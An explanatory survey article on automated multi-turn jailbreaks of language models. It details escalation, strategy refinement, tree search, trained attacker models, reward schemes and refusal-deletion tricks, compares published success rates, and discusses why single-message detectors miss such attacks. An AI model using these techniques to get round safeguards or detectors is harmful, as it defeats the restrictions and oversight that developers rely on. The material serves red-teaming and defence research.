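# Automated multi-turn attacks on language models, and defences that track intent across a conversation

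## What is a multi-turn attack, and why do checks on single messages miss it?

In a multi-turn attack, a user sends a language model a series of messages to try to get an answer it would refuse to give if asked directly. Companies that run chatbots train their models to decline certain requests, such as help with making weapons or breaking into computers, and many add separate software that screens the model's inputs and outputs. Much of this protection assumes that a dangerous request will arrive in a single message. Over a conversation, however, a user can start with harmless questions, ask for the answer in pieces, build on what the model has already written, and change course after a refusal.

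A multi-turn attack is one kind of jailbreak, which means getting a model to produce output that its developer trained or configured it to withhold. In a 2025 presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev calls the same idea misuse, defined as deliberately getting round the technical restrictions that a system's owner has put on its use. The restricted information doesn't have to be dangerous. It can be a trade secret, which is also a safer example to use.

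### A shop's chatbot and an unannounced kettle

For example, a shop might sell kitchen appliances through a chatbot that it has configured not to discuss unreleased products. The chatbot can read the stock system, which already lists a kettle due in spring. If a customer asks what is coming in spring, the chatbot politely refuses to answer.

A more patient customer sends five other messages. They first ask which kettles the shop sells, and then which of those it will stop restocking and when. In the third message, they ask which replacement filters are in stock and which kettles they fit, and the chatbot's answer includes one filter that fits nothing on sale. They then ask what size of kettle would take that filter. Finally, they ask for a catalogue entry, in the shop's usual style, for a kettle of that description arriving in the month when the shop stops restocking the old one. The chatbot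 writes it using the stock entry it should have kept back, which reveals the new kettle to the customer.

Suppose the shop runs a detector, the part of a deployed system that decides whether a message, answer or conversation is an attack. This one gives each message a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. The five messages might plausibly score 0.01, 0.05, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.15 (these numbers are invented). Each low score is correct for its message alone, since customers ask about filters and discontinued stock every day. The fifth message is a small writing task, and the words that would make it suspicious appear two or three messages earlier. A threshold of 0.1 would catch it, but would also block every customer who wants help with a product description. Adding up the scores does not help much either, because they total 0.29 and a long, innocent chat about kitchens could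 easily total more.

Someone who reads all five messages together can see that each question rules out possibilities the previous answer left open, until only the product the shop wants to keep quiet remains. But a customer with an old kettle and a worn filter could have asked the first four questions in good faith. A detector cannot observe intent, the purpose for which a user seeks the answers, and can only infer it.

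### How badly a message-by-message check can fail

In recent attacks, the malicious intent "resides in no single message", according to *SpecGuard* (2026), a paper on monitoring conversations. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects one detector, GradSafe. GradSafe pairs a user's message with a word of compliance ("Sure") and measures how closely the resulting training signal inside the model resembles the signal that openly harmful requests produce. They tested it on 149 successful attack conversations, which software had written using Crescendo, a method that starts with innocuous requests and escalates, and on 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection. GradSafe scored each user message separately, and the highest score was used as the score for the conversation.

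The detector's ROC-AUC was 0.50. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly picked attack scores higher than a randomly picked harmless conversation, so the detector did no better than random guessing. Another 51 attack runs had crashed, leaving only the original, openly harmful request from each. Adding those requests raised the ROC-AUC to 0.59, because the detector could pick up a harmful request written out in one place.

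This result covers one detector, with Llama 3.1 8B (a small open model) as the target, and the failure varied across datasets. GradSafe reached 0.76 on 537 conversations that people had written by hand, against the same WildChat material. It did worse when Sheta and colleagues gave it several user messages at a time, and on the Crescendo conversations, longer windows led it to rank successful attacks *below* ordinary chats. They attribute this to the harmless messages in the window diluting what little signal there is. Not every product checks messages one at a time, however. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) points out that several deployed moderation systems, including Meta's Llama Guard, already take in the surrounding conversation.

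### The attacker, the target and the judge

Tests of these attacks involve three roles. The target model is the model under attack. The attacker writes the messages, and is called the attacker model if it is a language model. The judge, a model or a person, scores whether the attack reached its goal.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematization of the research up to August 2026, reviewed 45 multi-turn methods and described them all with one loop:

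1. The attacker picks a strategy, or revises the last one, in light of everything that has happened so far.
2. It writes the next message from the goal, the strategy and the conversation to date.
3. The target model replies, and the message and reply join the trajectory, the ordered record of messages and answers up to that turn.
4. The judge compares the output with the goal and returns a score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the attack has succeeded. If not, the loop goes round again until the turns run out.

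The attack has a goal *T* and a budget of *N* turns. It succeeds if, at some turn *t* ≤ *N*, the judge *J* scores the output *Oₜ* at or above a threshold *τ*, so that *J*(*Oₜ*, *T*) ≥ *τ*. In the simplest case *Oₜ* is the latest reply, though some methods assemble it from several conversations. In the experiments that Li and colleagues ran themselves, GPT-4o judged replies on a scale from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or higher counted as success.

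The loop doesn't require a human, since the attacker can be a person, a fixed template, a language model, an optimisation program or a team of models. A refusal uses up one turn, but the attacker can continue and use the refusal to decide which approach to drop.

The judge and the detector have different jobs. The judge is given the goal *T* along with the output, so in the shop it would only have to decide whether a text describes the spring kettle. The detector has to notice that a customer is pursuing such a goal without being told what it is, and while the conversation is still going on. Most other customers have no such goal. A high score from the judge is therefore little evidence of how hard the same conversation would have been to detect.

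Such tests measure the attack success rate, the share of test goals that an attack achieves within a stated number of turns and attempts. Those limits matter a great deal, because an attack that keeps the best of many attempts will score higher than one that gets a single try, even if the two are equally good. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft Research, compares careless use of these rates to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under one treatment against three-year survival under another. The judge also introduces error. Researchers want to know whether the output really breaks the rule in question, and the judge's verdict is often a highly imperfect proxy for that.

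### Four ways to organise intent

Li and colleagues sort the 45 methods by how the attacker arranges the harmful purpose across the interaction. They then consider how much a detector would have to read to find that purpose, which they call the observation scope. A turn-level detector inspects the current message or reply with at most a little local context. A session-level detector has the full history of one conversation, and a cross-session detector can link several conversations and analyse them together.

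| How the attacker organises intent | What it would look like in the shop | What the detector must read |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating the dialogue | Each question makes the next one look natural | The whole conversation |
| Refining the strategy | After a refusal, the customer drops one line of questioning and tries another | Usually the whole conversation |
| Branching | The customer runs several versions of the chat and continues the promising ones | All the related branches together |
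| Splitting across sessions | One account asks about filters, another about discontinued stock, and someone combines the answers elsewhere | The separate conversations, linked |

Most methods belong to several rows. Crescendo, for instance, both escalates and refines. All but a few of the 45 methods escalate the dialogue, but only eight branch and three split the goal across sessions.

An ordinary filter that checks single messages can catch some multi-turn attacks. In the method-by-method table by Li and colleagues, six of the 45 methods are labelled "turn", meaning that one message is enough to expose the attack's purpose. Li and colleagues ran experiments only on escalation and refinement, because they found no implementations of branching and splitting (the bottom half of the table above) that suited controlled tests. Their claim that detecting branching and splitting requires reading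 across sessions follows from how the attacks work and seems right, but they did not measure it.

### What people managed by hand in 2024

The study that did most to expose the gap used no attacker model at all. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced red teamers, people who attack a system in order to test it, and gave them an ordinary chat window. (The lead author here is Nathaniel Li of Scale AI, a data and testing company; Siyuan Li of Shanghai Jiao Tong University led the 2026 systematization.)

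The goals were 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. A red teamer had up to 30 minutes for each. If the first red teamer only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and a third could step in if a reviewer rejected the result. Successes then had to pass a final GPT-4o filter. The targets were four published defences, all built on Meta's Llama-3-8B-instruct. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated single-turn attacks and counted a goal as reached if any of them succeeded.

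| Defence | People, many turns | Six automated attacks combined, one turn |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (its developers' own figure) |

The study's headline claim is a success rate above 70% against defences that had reported single-digit rates under automated single-turn attacks. That claim fits LAT and CYGNET well. Human attackers succeeded against RR about half the time, which is still six times the automated rate. DERTA was already weak, since the automated attacks together broke it on two-thirds of the goals. The comparison for CYGNET is inexact, because the automated success rate of zero comes from its developers' paper and their set-up may have differed.

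The human attacks had both a person behind them and many turns, while the automated ones had neither, so the gap cannot be credited to either difference alone. The fact that 91.6% of the successful HarmBench attacks needed more than one turn suggests that the turns mattered, and the researchers propose limiting people to a single turn as a future test. They also left out guard models and filters, so the rates show only how well the defences built into a small model held up in 2024.

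Scale AI released a dataset of 537 conversations drawn from the successful attempts, containing 2,912 prompts, or an average of 5.4 per conversation. GradSafe later did comparatively well on these same human-written conversations.

### Why automation came next

Human testing of this kind is slow. One pass over 240 goals at up to half an hour each can take 120 hours of skilled work for a single defence, not counting second attempts or reviews. A separate part of the study, on a model whose developers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge, took 240 hours for 43 questions. Li and colleagues at Scale AI said human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, and suggested this may be why most developers had tested their defences only with automated attacks. A developer who changes the model also has to pay for the testing again.

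CYGNET looked more robust than RR under automated attack but was easier for people to break, so a developer who relied on the automated scores would have ranked the two in the wrong order. Few automated attacks at the time used several turns. Crescendo did, but its code was not yet public when the study ran. The researchers called for stronger automated attacks and offered their conversations as material for building them. Benchmarks have been slower to change, and Cisco (2026) still describes HarmBench and other widely used safety tests as single-turn by design.

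The same arithmetic applies to an attacker. At about 15 minutes per success, the average in the Scale AI study, a person can pursue a few goals in an evening, while a program that runs the loop can pursue thousands, so the attacker can tolerate failure on most of them. Of the 45 methods that Li and colleagues catalogued two years later, the Scale AI study is the only one they list as run by people. Templates, language models and optimisers run the rest.

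## How does software generate attack conversations?

The main designs all repeat the same loop of choosing a strategy, sending a message, getting a reply and scoring it. They differ in how much the software decides once the conversation has started. In the simplest design, a person writes every message beforehand and the software only sends them. In the most elaborate, the software runs several conversations at once and drops those that go badly. Some attackers also improve from one conversation to the next, through training or by keeping notes on what worked.

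A test needs a judge only to count successful attacks, but most attack programs also use a score during the attack to decide whether the last message helped and what to send next.

### Scripts and templates

Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan described the Crescendo attack in 2024, and many later papers build on it or use it for comparison. Each message refers to what the target model has just written, so the next request looks like a small extension of the target's own answer. In the automated version, an attacker model writes the messages. It works from the goal and the conversation so far, using the latest replies to word a request that is slightly closer to the goal.

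A template removes even that choice. The five messages to the kitchen shop could have blanks for the appliance and the accessory, so that a blender and its jar can replace the kettle and its filter. Someone with a list of appliances could then produce hundreds of conversations in a few seconds.

*Automating Deception* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, November 2025) describes a pipeline that generates attack conversations from templates. GPT-5 listed 100 categories of illegal activity, with ten subcategories each, and 100 categories of offensive content, with five each. The software put each subcategory into a five-message template, using one template for illegal activity and another for offensive content, which gave 1,500 scenarios. It then sent each scenario's messages in sequence to seven models, and Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the replies.

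The program does not adapt to the target's replies. If the target refuses the second message, the program still sends the third, and it stops after the fifth. The researchers chose the framings in advance by trying several and keeping the ones that worked best.

As a control, they also sent each final message alone, without the four before it. On illegal activities, GPT-4o Mini complied with 33.5% of the full conversations but only 0.7% of the lone final messages. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 0.2% of the full conversations and 1.3% of the lone messages, so the earlier messages didn't help the attack. The offensive-content results are harder to interpret as evidence about multi-turn attacks, because GPT-4o complied with 73.8% of the final messages when they were sent alone and 66.0% after the full conversation.

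According to Li and colleagues, fixed schedules take few resources to run and are easy to reproduce, but they recover poorly once the target resists the planned route. Most later designs aim to fix that weakness.

### One model that reasons about its next message

GOAT, the Generative Offensive Agent Tester, lets a language model choose how to attack. In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024) at Meta gave a general-purpose model instructions covering seven types of attack. Before each message, the model reasons through the available methods, the target's last response and the next step. In the shop, it might ask outright about spring stock, note that the chatbot refused a question about unreleased products, and move on to accessories.

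On the JailbreakBench benchmark, GOAT succeeded on 97% of goals against Llama 3.1 and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo. In both figures, a goal counts as achieved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, a measure called ASR@10. The success rate for a single attempt could be far below 97%. If every goal were equally hard and the attempts were independent, an attack that worked 30% of the time would succeed at least once in ten attempts on about 97% of goals (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Real goals vary in difficulty, so this calculation doesn't give GOAT's actual single-attempt rate.

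AutoAdv, which Reddy, Saban and Zagula (2025), in *AutoAdv*, introduced, adds a memory that outlasts the conversation. After each success, the program matches the winning message against a list of 28 techniques and saves the ones it finds, together with the target, the turn number and the score. Before a later attack it ranks the saved techniques by four things:

- how often successful messages used them (30% of the ranking)
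- their average score (30%)
- how much of their success came against the same target (25%)
- how much came at about the same turn (15%)

The attacker model then receives the top five techniques and up to three past examples as part of its instructions.

When the target refuses, the attacker model tries to identify whether particular words, the directness of the request or a lack of detail caused the refusal, and rewrites the message accordingly. A separate component adjusts the attacker model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its wording varies. It raises the temperature after failures, and can raise it by a larger amount after a run of nearly identical low scores. The conversation ends at the first success or after a set number of turns (six in the experiments).

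With all its components enabled, AutoAdv had a 95% success rate against Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful requests. When Reddy and colleagues disabled one component at a time, the rate fell to 89% without the memory of past successes, 88% without the temperature control, and 78% without the human-written examples of jailbreaks. Although AutoAdv is highly automated, it therefore got much of its advantage from human work.

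The 95% also depends on a generous definition of success. AutoAdv scores a reply as

S = (C + L + 5(1 − R)) / 15,

where R is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and C and L rate how convincing and how specific the reply is, each from 1 to 5. Any score above 0.5 counts as a jailbreak. A reply that doesn't refuse, gets the lowest mark for being convincing and gets a 2 for being specific scores 8/15, or 0.53, and passes. So almost any reply short of a refusal counts, and 95% is closer to the share of requests that the target stopped refusing than to the share that produced something harmful and useful.

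### Dividing the work among several models

X-Teaming, which Salman Rahman and colleagues published in 2025, divides the attacker's job among several agents. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions. One plans the conversation, and others write the messages, check how close each reply comes to the goal, and rewrite messages that fall short. The system stores more than GOAT does because it keeps the plan and the checker's scores alongside the conversation. In the shop, the planner might prepare one approach that asks about spare parts and another that asks about discontinued stock, and the checker would report whether the last answer had narrowed down the kettle.

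Li and colleagues used X-Teaming's code to test whether attacks succeed more often when the software makes more decisions during the conversation. They built three versions. The fixed version followed a single plan throughout. The adaptive version chose from a pool of plans using a bandit, a simple algorithm that mostly picks the option with the best scores so far and occasionally tries another. In the agent version, a language model read the whole conversation and chose the plan. All three had seven turns and the same number of retries, used DeepSeek-V3 to write the messages, and took their goals from JailbreakBench.

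| Target model | Fixed plan | Adaptive choice | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

Success rose at each step on all four targets. JailbreakBench has only 100 goals, so chance could easily explain a gap as small as 0.27 to 0.34. The fixed and agent versions differ by at least 20 points on every target, which chance is unlikely to explain.

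The cause of the rise is less clear. The agent version has both more plans to choose from and a better way of choosing than the fixed version, and Li and colleagues say they compared whole configurations without isolating the components. They also held constant the number of messages the target received but not the amount of computing the attacker used, and an agent that rereads the conversation before each decision uses more computing than a fixed plan. The fixed plan still succeeded on roughly half the goals against two of the targets and three-quarters against a third, so an attacker who cares mainly about limiting computing might well settle for it.

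### Searching a tree of conversations

A program that uses a model through its programming interface can often go back and change what it said earlier in a conversation, unlike a person talking to a chatbot. Many of these interfaces keep no history, so the program sends the whole conversation again with every new message. It can return to the third turn, send a different fourth message, and compare the two replies.

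Tempest, which Andy Zhou and Ron Arel published in 2025, searches through a tree of partial conversations. It sends several alternative messages from the same point in a conversation and looks for partial compliance, meaning replies that give away some of what the attacker wants. Those replies become the starting points for the next round. The program also records what the target has given away in each branch and can use this when writing messages in other branches. The search ends when any branch succeeds.

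Suppose a program tries three messages at each point in a conversation with the shop. If it followed up every reply for five turns, it would send 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 messages. If it kept only the best three replies after each turn, it would send 3 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 39. An ordinary five-turn conversation would take only five messages. A turn limit is therefore a poor measure of how much work a tree search did, and a fair comparison has to include the number of messages sent to the target.

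The shop would see several customers, or one customer with several chats open, asking similar questions and mostly giving up. The successful branch would look like a short conversation that happened to go well.

### Training the attacker on whole conversations

The attackers described so far use ordinary language models with elaborate instructions. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. The model tries many conversations, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices that led to high scores.

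Earlier trained attackers mostly learned one message at a time. The attacker model proposed several versions of the next message, the target answered each, and training taught the attacker to prefer the version that drew the most harmful answer. This works poorly for a plan that takes several turns. In the shop example, the question about filters produces only a harmless list, so it would score close to zero, even though the rest of the conversation depends on it. Training would push the attacker towards asking about the spring kettle straight away.

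Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TROJail*, score the whole conversation instead. If the goal is *T* and the last reply of a conversation with *n* turns is *yₙ*, the reward is

R = r(yₙ, T),

where *r* measures how fully the reply achieves the goal. The program runs a group of conversations for the same goal and compares each one with the rest:

A = (R − average R of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

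A is called the advantage. If it is positive, training makes every message in that conversation more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. Suppose four conversations with the shop score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the first conversation gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. The filter question, which made the first conversation's success possible, now gets the same positive advantage as the rest of that conversation. The training method, GRPO, also limits how much a single update can change the model.

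A single score for a whole conversation provides little feedback, however, and most early attempts fail. Xiong and colleagues looked for signs of progress that appear before the end. In one experiment, they inserted messages at six levels of harmfulness into existing conversations, either at the start or halfway through. Moderately harmful messages raised the average final score, while the most harmful ones triggered refusals and lowered it well below its original level. In another experiment, they compared successful and failed conversations turn by turn. In successful attacks, the replies became steadily more similar in meaning to the goal, but their harmfulness jumped only at the last turn.

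TROJail turns both observations into small rewards for each turn *t*:

- hₜ = 0 if the target refuses, and r(yₜ, T) otherwise
- sₜ = (t / n) × similarity(yₜ, T)

The factor *t*/*n* makes similarity count for more as the conversation goes on. The program puts these rewards on a common scale, then adds each message's reward to those of all later turns. It multiplies this sum by a chosen weight and adds the result to the advantage A.

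A detector can't measure the steady rise in similarity as the program does, by comparing each reply with *T*, because it doesn't have *T*. The rise would otherwise be a useful warning, since it appears several turns before the harmful reply. The shop's software would have to infer that the conversation was heading towards an unannounced kettle before it could measure how close it had come.

### Which message earned the reward?

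Even with these additions, every message in a successful conversation receives the same share of the final reward. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the messages contribute equally to the attack. They took finished conversations, removed one earlier message and its reply, kept the attacker's last message unchanged, and had the target answer again. If the new answer was safe, they counted the removed turn as critical to the attack.

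In successful conversations, 47.1% of the turns tested were critical by this measure, and the attack still worked when any one of the other 52.9% was removed. Removing a turn from a failed conversation did not change the outcome in 94.1% of cases. In the remaining 5.9%, the attack then succeeded, so the removed turn had been preventing success.

The 52.9% probably overstates how much of a conversation is padding. If two messages produce the same clue, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both look unnecessary. A target model can also answer the same message differently between runs, so some of the changes will be due to chance.

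Their method, TRACE, uses the same procedure to divide up the reward. For each earlier turn in a successful conversation it computes

cₜ = r(yₙ, T) − r(yₙ′, T),

where *yₙ′* is the target's new final answer with turn *t* removed. The larger the drop, the more the turn mattered. The program converts these drops into weights *mₜ* that average 1, and multiplies the advantage by them:

Aₜ = mₜ × A − penalty if the target refused at turn t.

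Suppose the drops for the first four messages to the shop are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 (invented numbers again). At full strength, TRACE's formula gives these messages weights of about 0.2, 0.4, 2.7 and 0.7, so the third message, about the filters, gets more than ten times as much credit as the opening question about which kettles the shop sells. In practice, a setting blends these weights with equal ones. The last message in the conversation always keeps a weight of 1.

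Removing a turn from a failed conversation rarely changes the outcome, so TRACE handles these conversations differently. It compares each message with those at the same stage of successful conversations against the same target. It assigns more blame to a message if its level of harmfulness is unusual for that stage, or if it has drifted too far from the goal.

He et al. gave each method one attempt of up to five turns per goal, using 414 goals and targeting three small open models. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, as their attacker, whereas X-Teaming ran on the much larger GPT-4o.

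| Attack | Average success in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Crescendo | 28.7% |
| X-Teaming | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B without training | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on the final score only | 72.4% |
| TROJail | 70.0% |
| TRACE, trained against the model it attacks | 85.0% |
| TRACE, trained against two models together | 87.1% |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself, which took the small model from 29.0% to 72.4%. Dividing the credit by turn and adding the refusal penalty together contributed another 12.6 points. The paper's headline figure, a relative improvement of about 25% over the strongest reinforcement-learning baseline, compares the last row with TROJail. But plain training on the final score did slightly better than TROJail in this test, and the relative improvement over plain training is about 17% for an attacker trained against a single model. These results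 suggest that TROJail's extra rewards didn't help, though differences in set-up could explain that.

An attacker trained and graded with the same scorer can also learn to get high scores without achieving the goal. He and colleagues used one classifier for both jobs, so they repeated the evaluation with two other judges and found that TRACE still outperformed the methods it was compared with.

Attackers can learn tactics that are specific to the model they train against. An attacker trained only against gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, succeeded on 56.0% of goals against Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 80% for an attacker trained against Llama. Training against both models together largely closed the gap.

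### Remembering refusals

AutoAdv saves its successes for later attacks. In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard (2026) looked at what an attacker should remember about its failures during a single attack. Their system, R³, needs no training and uses four models: the attacker, the target, an evaluator that scores each reply for risk from 0 to 100, and a model that keeps a short summary of the attack so far.

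If a message doesn't raise the risk score above the best so far, R³ deletes that message and its reply from the conversation and tries again. The summary still records what the attacker tried, why it failed and what remains to be tried. In the shop, the chatbot would refuse a direct question about spring stock, and the program would then resend the conversation without the question or the refusal. The chatbot would have no record of the exchange, but the attacker would know not to ask that way again. Novikova and colleagues call this asymmetric memory.

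They removed one part at a time to see which mattered. The table shows success within five runs and the average number of tokens (word fragments that models process) per task.

| Version | Success within five runs | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 51.1% | 6,092 |
| Deletes failures, gets an explanation of each instead of a summary | 48.3% | 6,277 |
| Deletes failures and forgets them | 36.1% | 7,570 |
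| Never deletes failures | 35.6% | 6,201 |

Deleting a failed message without keeping a record of it was no better than leaving it in. Keeping a record, as either a summary or a plain explanation, raised success by 12 to 15 percentage points. The 2.8-point difference between the summary and the explanation is too small to mean much. The percentages are averages over two benchmarks, one of which probably has only 15 tasks, since its published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth. A single task there would shift the average by more than 2.8 points.

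The experiments also cast doubt on the common assumption that a higher score means an attack is closer to working. On the larger benchmark, a conversation was two to five times as likely to succeed later once it rose out of the lowest fifth of the risk scale, but further increases added little. Conversations that reached the top fifth without succeeding often got stuck, because almost no later message could beat the existing best score. Only 8.7% of them went on to succeed, compared with 18.8% of those whose best score was in the middle of the scale. The evaluator could detect that the target had started to engage with the request, but its scores were a poor measure of progress after that.

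About half of the messages R³ sent were eventually deleted, so the final transcript can leave out half of the messages sent. Deleting them requires the attacker to control the history that reaches the model. If the shop's own server kept a record of refused questions, deleting them from the conversation would no longer hide them.

### What an attempt costs

Researchers usually report the cost of an attack in turns, messages or tokens, and their budgets are small.

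| Attack | Budget for each goal | Goals in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Template pipeline | One conversation of 5 turns | 1,500 |
| AutoAdv | Up to 6 turns | 100 |
| GOAT | Up to 10 attempts | 100 |
| X-Teaming, as run by Li and colleagues | 7 turns, with a fixed number of retries | 100 |
| TRACE | One attempt of up to 5 turns | 414 |
| R³ | Up to 20 messages per run, for 5 runs | About 105 |

R³'s 6,092 tokens per task would cost about six cents at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, or 61 cents if the full bill were ten times higher. The human testers in the Scale AI study needed about 15 minutes of skilled work for each success.

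Training an attacker also requires many conversations with the target. TRACE learned from 520 harmful requests, with a group of conversations for each, and every successful five-turn conversation needed up to four more answers from the target to assign credit to its turns. These extra calls end with training, and the resulting attacker is a small model that its owner can run without paying a provider for each message. No provider can monitor that model as it runs, whereas an attack that uses GPT-4o to write its messages passes through OpenAI's systems at least once.

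These studies have generated hundreds or thousands of conversations. Kumarappan and Mujoo sent five messages and one control message for each of 1,500 scenarios, or 9,000 messages per model and 63,000 across all seven models. Researchers no longer need a large laboratory to do this. Two of AutoAdv's three authors listed a high school as their affiliation, and the AutoAdv, TROJail and TRACE teams all published their code. These were all research runs on benchmark goals, so they show how easily someone could generate attacks, but not how many people are doing it.

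A method's success rate can differ greatly from one paper to another. X-Teaming scored 77.0% against Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench in tests by Xiong and colleagues, but 38.4% against the same model and benchmark in tests by He and colleagues. GOAT's developers reported 88% against GPT-4 Turbo in ten attempts, while Novikova and colleagues measured at most 15.6% for GOAT against GPT-4o in five attempts on HarmBench, and at most 40.0% on their other benchmark. Novikova and colleagues also used different benchmarks, a different attacker model and a different judge from GOAT's developers. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own method than the ones they compare it with. A ranking within one paper is therefore better evidence than a percentage taken from it, though it still calls for some caution when the researchers' own system comes first.

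### The same tools in developers' hands

Most of these programs come from people who describe their work as testing. Meta built GOAT to find weaknesses in language models and wanted it to behave more like an ordinary user than earlier automated attacks did. A company can run such a program each time it changes a model. Researchers who study detectors also depend on these programs. For example, the GradSafe test used automated Crescendo.

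The conversations can also be used as training data. X-Teaming's developers released a large collection, XGuard-Train, and He and colleagues reused TRACE's credits to teach a model to respond more carefully in the early turns that make a later jailbreak possible.

Rigid designs make it easier to compare models in testing, an advantage their success rates don't measure. A template can send exactly the same messages to every model, so a developer can compare this month's version with last month's. A saved conversation from GOAT or R³ is harder to reuse because each message responds to what one particular model said. If a new model answers the second message differently, the third may no longer make sense. To test the new model properly, the developer has to run the attacker again, which will produce a different set of conversations.

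The measured success rate also depends on which model the attacker was trained on. A version of TRACE trained only on gpt-oss-20b succeeded 56% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, while a version trained on a better-suited model could reach about 80%. A low score against an off-the-shelf attacker may therefore reflect only how the attacker was trained, not how well the target resists attacks.

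## How often do automated conversations succeed against current models?

Recently measured success rates range from about 8% to 88%, depending mainly on the model attacked. The broadest set comes from Cisco, which published results in May 2026 for 15 closed models (models that customers can use over the internet but cannot download). Cisco has a commercial interest in showing that models need outside protection, because it sells AI Defense, a security product for AI systems, and says it designed the study to inform products of that kind.

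### Fifteen closed models

Cisco sent each model 2,006 single messages, or 30,090 in total. It also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, about 97 conversations per model. The attacks used role-play, misdirection, rewording after a refusal, splitting a request into pieces, and gradual escalation.

| Model | Success, single message | Success, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
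| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Five Claude models | 2.2–3.6% | 11.2–16.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Multi-turn attacks succeeded about 12% and 13% of the time against Mini and Nano, two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, which is half the rate for the full model. Success rates depended much less on the attack strategy than on the model. Averaged over all 15 models, gradual escalation succeeded 20% of the time and role-play 30%.

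Multi-turn attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 nine times as often as single-message attacks, which rarely worked. In an earlier Cisco study of eight downloadable models, multi-turn attacks succeeded between 26% and 93% of the time, two to ten times the single-message rates, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*. Amazon's three Nova models were exceptions to this pattern, all resisting multi-turn attacks much better than single-message ones.

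Cisco doesn't explain the Nova results, but the test design may be part of the reason. Many of the single messages already used tricks such as impersonation or a softened paraphrase, so a model that is vulnerable to those tricks would score badly on them even if it resists gradual persuasion. The difference between the two columns therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the extra turns, and Cisco describes its design as comparative rather than causal.

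The study's cleanest comparison is between two settings of Grok 4.1 Fast, which customers can run with or without reasoning, a mode in which the model works through a request before answering. In the same tests, multi-turn attacks succeeded 88.3% of the time without reasoning and 43.5% with it. This is one model, so the result doesn't show that reasoning protects models in general. But two businesses using the same model could face very different risks because of a setting their users never see.

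Cisco tested the models without the instructions and content filters that a finished product usually has. The kitchen shop's chatbot would have at least the instructions. Amy Chang, who leads this research at Cisco, says in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that such safeguards reduce the risk without eliminating it. That is plausible, but the study did not measure the size of the reduction.

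### Eight per cent of what?

The multi-turn figures are also easy to misread because Cisco counted attacks, not conversations, and the average conversation contained 4.8 attacks. If Cisco divided its tests evenly among the models, Nova 2 Lite faced about 466 attacks across 97 conversations, and about 37 of those attacks succeeded, which is the 7.9% in the table. The successes could have been spread over as many as 37 conversations or as few as eight, so a persistent user's chance of succeeding at least once in a conversation with Nova 2 Lite is somewhere between 8% and 38%.

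The exact order of the models is uncertain too. Seven models, the five Claude models and the two small versions of GPT-5.4, scored between 11% and 16%. With 466 attacks per model, the margin of error on each score would be about three points either way if the attacks were independent. Attacks within one conversation are not independent, so the true margin is probably wider.

### Newer models, two attack programs

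Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) report more recent success rates in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, including rates for several models newer than any in Cisco's study. They took 159 goals from HarmBench and attacked each model with two programs that plan their attacks, ActorBreaker and the multi-agent X-Teaming. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the messages for both. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as success. Each attack had five turns, and those that failed got up to five more.

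| Target model | X-Teaming, 5 turns | X-Teaming, up to 10 | ActorBreaker, 5 turns | ActorBreaker, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 90.6% | 32.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 81.1% | 37.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 26.4% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 18.2% | 13.2% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 15.1% |

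The two older open models, Llama and Qwen, did worst against both programs. Newer models still differ widely, and X-Teaming reached nearly half its goals against Gemini 3.8 Flash in five turns.

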